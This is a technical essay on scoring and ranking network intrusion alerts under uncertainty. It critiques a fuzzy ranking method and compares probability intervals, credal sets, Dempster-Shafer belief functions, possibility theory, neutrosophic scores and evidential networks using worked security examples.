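The exponential gives severity a large effect on the score. A well-known attack of severity 9 has a relevance of 8.1 and is worth 273 points in first place, while one of severity 5 is worth 22. Suppose a queue contains both attacks and one false alarm. Ranking the false alarm second, ahead of the milder attack, lowers the score only to 0.99. Ranking the milder attack first and the severe one second lowers it to 0.68. A ranking can therefore score well even if it does a poor job of separating real alerts from false ones, as long as severe attacks come first.

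The measure also resembles Moran's method by construction. With $\kappa = 1$, the ranking score is $c\,(1 + u \log h)$. If the logarithm of the height is −1, this equals the relevance that the test rewards. Both formulas mark down novel attacks by the same hand-set factor, so a high score partly reflects the overlap between them. Under this measure, finding a novel attack of severity 9 is worth no more than finding a well-known one of severity 5, which few security teams would accept.

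The perfect score for severity under the degraded detector is itself suspicious. About 42% of that detector's alerts on the validation data were false. If a false alarm takes its severity from the attack the detector wrongly reported, some false alarms should have ranked near the top of the queue. Moran at one point describes the queue as the true attacks that the detector flagged, which would exclude false alarms, but elsewhere blames false alarms for the collapse of the ranking by probability. Unless the severities came from the detector's own predictions, the experiment gave the severity-based rankings information that a working system would lack.

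Moran also changed the probabilities while keeping the alerts the same, to imitate a detector that has drifted out of calibration. Raising every probability by 15% lowered the weighted sum's score by 1.5% and did not change the fuzzy method's score. Adding random noise lowered the weighted sum's score by 0.7% but raised the fuzzy method's by 1.9%. Moran takes these results as evidence of robustness. They may equally mean that the probability was contributing little, since adding noise to good information usually makes it less useful.

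None of this tests unseen attacks. Moran planned to train on Monday and Tuesday and test on Thursday and Friday, or to use a random split if attacks made up less than 5% of the training traffic. The reported test alerts include denial-of-service and Heartbleed attacks, both recorded on the Wednesday, so Moran evidently used the random split, and the same kinds of attack could appear in training and testing.

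Moran's method can rank a rare and dangerous attack far below a less severe one, as it did with one of those Heartbleed alerts. Heartbleed exploits a flaw in a common encryption library to read a server's memory. The alert had a severity of 9.84 and an attack probability of 0.96, but its height was 0.5, the same as the default for novel attacks. The method ranked it 13,886th, while a denial-of-service alert with a severity of 7.80 came 403rd. A team that can review 200 alerts a day would have reached neither. Ranking by severity alone would have put the Heartbleed alert in the top 945.

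The ranks also show an inconsistency in the formula. With base-10 logarithms and the largest spread the method allows, the Heartbleed alert would score 8.36, above the denial-of-service alert's 7.68. With natural logarithms, the scores are 6.43 and 7.52, which fits the published order. The experiments therefore seem to have used natural logarithms, which make every penalty 2.3 times larger and would lower the novel attack's score in the invented example from 6.80 to 5.23.

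Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, issued the challenge that probability can do better anything that other methods can do with uncertainty. The obvious way to take up that challenge here is to sort alerts by severity multiplied by probability, a simple version of the expected-loss ranking described earlier. The Heartbleed alert then scores 9.42 and the denial-of-service alert 7.80, so Heartbleed comes first. Moran dismisses products of severity and confidence as ad hoc and did not include one in the comparison.

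## Intervals, belief functions and indeterminacy scores

Moran's fuzzy ranking needed a calibrated probability, but that does not answer Walley's objection that giving one exact probability overstates what is known when evidence is scarce. Several other formalisms describe an alert with two or three numbers, or with a set of distributions.

| Formalism | Values for "this flow is an attack" | What they measure |
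|---|---|---|
| Probability interval | Lower and upper probability | The range that the evidence leaves open |
| Belief function | Belief and plausibility | Evidence for the claim, and evidence not against it |
| Possibility theory | Necessity and possibility | How far the evidence excludes the alternatives, and how well the claim fits it |
| Fuzzy set | One degree of membership | How well the flow fits a category with blurred edges |
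| Neutrosophic logic | Truth, indeterminacy and falsity | Support for, undecided and against, with no fixed total |

### Vague categories and unknown facts

A workstation that sends 4,000 packets in two seconds might be a "heavy sender" to degree 0.7. The word "heavy" is vague even when the exact packet count is known, so more data will not change the 0.7. The probability that an intruder controls the workstation is different because it concerns a fact, and inspecting the machine closely could change it to 0 or 1.

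Fuzzy membership therefore suits categories such as "severe" or "outside normal hours", but not the question of whether someone stole a password, which has a yes-or-no answer even if nobody knows it yet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes vague evidence from unspecific evidence. Evidence that a coin's bias is "about 2/3" is vague but specific, while evidence that the bias is definitely between 2/3 and 1 is exact but unspecific. An interval with sharp ends fits the second kind of evidence better than the first.

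### Sets of probabilities

*Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) defines a credal set as a closed and convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. With two outcomes, the set is an interval. The lower probability of an attack is the smallest value that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. When evidence arrives, each member updates its own distribution by Bayes' theorem, and the updated distributions form the new set.

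Suppose a team knows only that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 flows are malicious, and its detector raises an alert that is 990 times more likely for a malicious flow than for a benign one.

| Base rate | Odds of attack after the alert | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0099 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.099 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 49.8% |

The probability of an attack lies between about 1% and 50%. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, responding is the better choice when the probability exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. This threshold falls inside the interval, so the decision is undetermined. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and responding is better for every probability in the interval.

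A Bayesian who wants a single answer at a cost ratio of 10 has to choose a base rate. The arithmetic midpoint of the two extremes, about 1 in 2,000, gives a 33% chance of attack, which clearly favors responding. The geometric midpoint, 1 in 10,000, gives 9.0%, which marginally favors ignoring the alert. Neither midpoint is obviously the better choice. The interval shows that the choice matters and that the team should find out whether the base rate is above or below about 1 in 9,900, where the decision changes.

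With more than two outcomes, a credal set contains more information than a list of intervals. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but the separate intervals do not show that these probabilities always add up to 2/3.

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution justifies both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. The encyclopedia also reports a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people act as if someone could manipulate the odds. That suspicion is reasonable when the opponent is an intruder.

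Intervals are also useful when nobody knows how events depend on one another. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) gives each piece of evidence about who launched an attack a probability with a margin, such as 0.8 ± 0.1, and assumes nothing about the distribution inside the margin. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest probability of any conclusion. If two statements each have a probability of 0.7 to 0.9, the probability that at least one is true lies between 0.7 and 1. The three alerts from earlier each had a 0.3 chance of being real. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance that all three are real is between 0 and 0.3, and the chance that at least one is real is between 0.3 and 0.9.

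The ends of an interval have to come from somewhere. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* describes two standard constructions. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses a set of priors whose strength is a chosen number $s$. If $n$ of $N$ reviewed alerts were real, the interval for the next one is

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+s},\ \frac{n+s}{N+s}\right]$$

With $s = 2$, the interval is 0% to 100% before any reviews and 9.9% to 10.9% after 20 of 200 reviewed alerts prove real. The other construction, ε-contamination, mixes one distribution with any other, giving the other a chosen weight ε. With ε = 0.1, a score of 0.30 becomes an interval from 0.27 to 0.37.

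### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main decision rules for a set of probability distributions. Maximin picks the option whose worst expected result over the set is best. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality discards an option only if a single alternative beats it under every distribution. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes that E-admissibility and maximality both reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has one member.

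In this example, the alert has a probability between 1% and 50%, and the costs are those from the section on decisions: 1 unit for wrongly blocking a flow, 10 for a miss and 0.2 for a review.

| Option | Expected cost at the lower end | Expected cost at the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.10 | 4.98 |
| Review | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Block | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Maximin selects review. E-admissibility and maximality both rule out blocking, because its expected loss is higher than that of review throughout the interval. Both rules keep two options, reviewing the flow and ignoring it, because ignoring it has the lowest expected loss near the interval's lower end.

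The rules give different results if review has a loss of 0.95. At every probability, either ignoring or blocking then has a lower expected loss than review, so E-admissibility discards review and keeps the other two. Maximality keeps all three, since neither ignoring nor blocking beats review across the whole interval. Maximin still picks review. In Troffaes's example of six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, maximin also picks a bet that E-admissibility rejects.

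Troffaes does not recommend one decision rule over the others. An advantage of E-admissibility and maximality is that better evidence can only narrow the list of options, whereas maximin usually returns one option even in complete ignorance. Software that has to act within milliseconds needs a single option. If a person can step in, a list of two or more is a natural signal to abstain.

### Combining detectors with belief functions

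Dempster–Shafer theory starts from a mass function $m$, which divides a total of 1 among sets of hypotheses and gives none to the empty set. Mass on a set represents evidence that points to the set without distinguishing among its members. *FNBT* (2025) gives the standard definitions of belief and plausibility:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B) \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B)$$

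Suppose a detector puts 0.4 on a flood, 0.3 on "flood or port scan", 0.1 on benign traffic and 0.2 on all three together.

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Port scan | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attack of either kind | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Benign | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Softmax over the three classes cannot express "an attack, but I can't tell which kind" separately from an even split between the two. A credal set can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* treats belief functions as, to some extent, a special case of sets of probabilities. The distinctive part of the theory is Dempster's rule for combining two sources:

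$$m_{12}(C) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{A \cap B = C} m_1(A)\,m_2(B) \qquad K = \sum_{A \cap B = \emptyset} m_1(A)\,m_2(B)$$

The rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other, assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common, and throws away the share $K$ that has nothing in common. Here are two detectors that judge one flow:

| | Second: attack 0.5 | Second: benign 0.2 | Second: either 0.3 |
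|---|---|---|---|
| First: attack 0.6 | Attack 0.30 | Conflict 0.12 | Attack 0.18 |
| First: benign 0.1 | Conflict 0.05 | Benign 0.02 | Benign 0.03 |
| First: either 0.3 | Attack 0.15 | Benign 0.06 | Either 0.09 |

The conflict $K$ is 0.17. Dividing the remaining masses by $1 - K = 0.83$ gives 0.76 for attack, 0.13 for benign and 0.11 for either, so belief in an attack is 0.76 and its plausibility is 0.87. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) describes the pignistic transform, which a team can use to turn this result into a single probability to act on. The transform splits the undecided mass equally between attack and benign, giving an attack probability of 0.81.

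That 0.81 doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If 2 flows in 100,000 are malicious, the team can enter the base rate as a third source, with a mass of 0.00002 on "attack" and 0.99998 on "benign". Dempster's rule then gives an attack probability of about 0.00007. A team that leaves out the base rate because it doesn't know the exact figure still commits the base-rate fallacy.

The rule also counts evidence twice if the sources overlap. If the second detector were a copy of the first, belief in an attack would rise from 0.6 to 0.82 without any new information.

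### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In a security version, one detector assigns 0.99 to a flood and 0.01 to a port scan, while another assigns 0.99 to benign traffic and 0.01 to a port scan. The port scan is the only explanation that both detectors support, and the product of their values for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule divides this product by $1-K$, which is also 0.0001, and so assigns a belief of 1 to the port scan, even though each detector gave it only 0.01.

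Defenders of the rule reply that it applies only to distinct and reliable sources, a condition that *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) also states. If both detectors are reliable, the first has ruled out benign traffic and the second has ruled out a flood, so only a port scan remains. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer when the likelihoods contain the same zeros.

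If the team instead moves 10% of each detector's mass to "any of the three", in case the detector is faulty, the result is 0.47 for a flood, 0.47 for benign traffic, 0.01 for a port scan and 0.05 undecided. Even moving 1% reduces the port scan to about 0.015.

This reply is logically convincing, but it leaves the problem of choosing the allowance. A detector that an intruder has learned to evade is unreliable in exactly the cases that matter. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) still treats high conflict as an open research area, nearly half a century after Zadeh's example.

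### Early detectors with belief functions and possibilities

Guyet, Quiniou and colleagues (2009), in *Self-adaptive web intrusion detection system*, combined four simple detectors of malicious web requests with Dempster's rule. Each used one feature, such as the distribution of characters in a request or the share of errors in a session. Before normalisation, each detector's mass on "unknown" was one minus its precision on the training data, so it did not rise when a new request looked strange.

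Guyet and colleagues inserted about 2,500 intrusive requests into a million real ones. When the detectors updated themselves after disagreements, the system caught 79% of the intrusions with a false-positive rate of 0.002, and about half its alerts were correct. Without updating, it caught 97% with a false-positive rate of 0.022, and only a tenth of its alerts were correct. These figures show the effect of updating, but the contribution of belief functions is unknown because the study did not compare Dempster's rule with a simple average or any other way of combining the four detectors.

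*Efficient Intrusion Detection Using Evidence Theory*, by Debicha, Mees and colleagues, later addressed reliability more directly by discounting each source according to how well it separates normal from abnormal behaviour. On NSL-KDD, their classifier performed comparably to other methods on the standard test file and better than some on a harder subset.

Possibility theory gives each outcome a possibility between 0 and 1, with at least one outcome at 1. The possibility of "scan or flood" is the larger of their two possibilities, and the necessity of a claim is one minus the possibility of its opposite. If benign traffic has a possibility of 1, a scan 0.4 and a flood 0.2, then an attack has a possibility of 0.4 and a necessity of 0. Someone who uses the maximum as a betting price loses money, but taking the maximum is harmless when the numbers are upper bounds on probabilities. The possibilities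 in this example are also the plausibilities of a belief function with masses of 0.6 on benign, 0.2 on "benign or scan" and 0.2 on all three.

*Hybrid Intrusion Detection and Prediction multiAgent System HIDPAS* adds possibilities to a Bayesian network, a graph of variables, each with a table of conditional probabilities. It converts every probability distribution into a possibility distribution. The conversion formula uses logarithms and exponents, but most of it cancels out, leaving each class's possibility equal to its own probability plus the probabilities of all the less likely classes.

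For the example flow from the first section, with scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the possibilities are 1, 0.156 and 0.042. The intervals are then 0.844 to 1 for denial of service, 0 to 0.156 for benign traffic and 0 to 0.042 for a port scan. The paper presents the width of an interval as a measure of imprecise knowledge, but a score of 0.844 gives the same interval whether it comes from ten training examples or a million.

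The system picks the most probable class among those whose interval is narrow enough. If its final intervals looked like these and the width limit were 0.1, it would choose "port scan", the least likely of the three.

The reported gains are nevertheless large. On the KDD'99 data, the share of remote-to-local attacks classified correctly rose from 19% with ordinary probabilities to 80%, and the share of user-to-root attacks from 31% to 94%. The system also classified all 60,593 normal connections correctly, although it had reduced seven of its nine features to two values each. The intervals add no data, so something else must explain the improvement, and the paper doesn't say what.

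### NeutroSENSE and its indeterminacy score

Florentin Smarandache's neutrosophic logic gives a statement separate degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity. *Deciding When Not to Decide* (Al-Masri, 2025) applies it to detecting attacks on internet-connected devices. Its system, NeutroSENSE, averages the class probabilities of a random forest, XGBoost and a logistic regression.

Truth is the averaged probability of the predicted class, and falsity is the total for the other classes. Indeterminacy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. The example flow would have a truth of 0.844, a falsity of 0.156 and an indeterminacy of 0.48.

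Truth and falsity always add up to 1 here, so falsity adds no information, and indeterminacy is just entropy. Al-Masri says that the study did not benchmark the method against entropy or the margin between the top classes. A comparison with entropy would have shown no difference, because the two scores rank every flow identically.

The system was 97% accurate, with a mean indeterminacy of 0.62 on its errors and 0.24 on its correct labels. Accuracy exceeded 99.8% on flows with an indeterminacy of at most 0.4. Since the overall error rate was about 2.7%, that threshold must have flagged more than 90% of the mistakes. This is good evidence that entropy can be used to find errors on familiar attacks.

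The 97% comes from a test set drawn after Al-Masri balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. The test set may therefore contain near-copies of training examples. On a separate test set with the original class proportions, XGBoost alone reached 97.97%. Al-Masri reports no figure for the ensemble on that set.

Al-Masri also claims that indeterminacy is a strong proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and criticises ordinary ensembles for hiding disagreement between models inside one score. NeutroSENSE hides it too, because it averages the models' predictions before calculating the entropy. Its score is therefore the total uncertainty described earlier, which does not separate noise from disagreement. An earlier design by Kraipeerapun and colleagues, which Al-Masri cites, trains separate networks for truth and falsity. Their outputs need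 not add up to 1, so a third number could add information.

The rules for abstention also have problems. To choose a threshold, Al-Masri multiplies accuracy by the share of flows the system labels. That product is the share of all flows labelled correctly, which abstaining can never increase, so it peaked at a threshold where the system abstained on almost nothing. The alternative rule sets a threshold at the 80th percentile for each class, which sends a fifth of every class to an analyst, however easy the class is. On a network with a million flows a day, the analyst would receive about 200,000 of them.

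### Evidential and credal networks

An evidential network replaces softmax with an estimate of how much evidence supports each class. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. With $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, the belief in class $k$, the leftover uncertainty $u$ and the expected probability are

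$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S} \qquad u = \frac{K}{S} \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}$$

The beliefs and $u$ add up to 1.

| Evidence for benign, flood, scan | Expected probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0, 97, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.03 |

Where a Bayesian network needs many draws to separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence, this network can do so in a single forward pass. But the formulas do not ensure that it outputs little evidence for an unfamiliar flow, which depends on how it is trained.

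Evidential networks also rely on precise distributions. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) explains that fixing a base rate for each class and a prior weight makes the beliefs and $u$ correspond to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that assuming a Dirichlet distribution limits robustness in unforeseen situations. *EVINET* (2025) warns that the usual prior weight, equal to the number of classes, can cause overconfidence, so it has the network learn the weight instead.

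Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification*, tested an evidential network on a simulated office network. The attacker had to find a password and then the machine it opened, and the classifier inferred which of three stages the attack had reached. Its inputs were 0s and 1s describing the state of the office network, plus two labels marking the attacker's progress. To teach the classifier what unfamiliar data look like, the researchers flipped each input bit with 40% probability.

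On clean data, uncertainty was low for correct predictions and higher for mistakes. Corrupting the labels made uncertainty in the two groups converge, because some corrupted labels looked like common legitimate ones. The network recognised corrupted observations more reliably than corrupted labels. With heavy noise, its accuracy fell below the one in three expected from random guessing.

The failure is informative because an intruder would also try to produce records that look ordinary. The success is weaker evidence because the test used the same kind of random corruption as the training, and a new attack technique is not random noise. Gaudenzi and colleagues call the work preliminary and plan to repeat it with several random seeds.

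There is even less evidence for credal networks, which output a set of distributions over the classes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends them as more cautious than Bayesian models that rely on precise priors, but published tests on intrusion data are hard to find. A team would also need to turn each set into a number it can sort by. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the obvious measure, the volume of the set, works poorly with more than two classes.

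### Bets, width and arbitrary numbers

The Dutch book that works against fuzzy values does not work against a credal set. Someone whose probability of attack runs from 0.01 to 0.50 will buy a ticket that pays 1 unit if there is an attack for no more than 0.01, and sell it for no less than 0.50. Troffaes explains that such prices lead to a sure loss exactly when no probability distribution satisfies all the stated bounds. Shakarian and colleagues give an example of contradictory bounds, in which the probability that either of two countries launched a worm is 0.4 but the probability that both did is at least 0.5. Software can check for such contradictions before anyone relies on the intervals.

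Adam Elga raised a subtler problem about bets, which Chandler examines in work on sequential choice. Suppose the probability that an alert is real lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One bet loses 10 units if the alert is real and wins 15 if it is not, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both wins 5 units for certain. Yet under E-admissibility, someone may decline the first bet because it loses on average at 0.7, and then decline the second because it loses on average at 0.3.

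A person who plans a response to both offers together would not refuse both, but Elga objects that the second decision should not depend on a bet that is no longer available. A security team can largely avoid the problem by fixing its policy for all alerts in advance, but software that resolves each undetermined case separately is still exposed to it.

New information can also widen an interval, an effect called dilation. Suppose an analyst gives an alert a probability of exactly 0.5 of being real. An untested tool labels alerts "real" at an unknown rate between 0.1 and 0.9, regardless of whether they are. A colleague who knows the answer reveals only that the tool labeled this alert correctly. The probability that the alert is real now equals the tool's rate, so it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The range would be the same if the colleague had said the tool was wrong. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty,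 learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, examine two possible remedies, a different updating rule and a restriction on which sets of probabilities are reasonable.

The most practical complaint is that intervals are often too wide to act on. An interval from 0 to 1 stays the same even after an alert that is 990 times more likely during an attack than otherwise, because the set includes prior probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which the alert can't change. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this problem when a team can review similar alerts, but not for an attack that happens only once. Defenders of imprecision accept wide intervals. Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, even for someone who is perfectly clear about their own beliefs.

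The ends of an interval are also exact numbers that someone has to choose, like $s$, ε or the allowance for a faulty detector. Often the exact choice does not matter. In the example with a miss worth 200 false alarms, the lower base rate could fall from 1 in 100,000 to almost 1 in 200,000 and the team should still respond. But a set of probabilities is as arbitrary as a single one when the threshold is almost exactly at the lower end of the interval, as it is with a miss worth 101 false alarms. A tiny change to that end then determines whether the case is settled.
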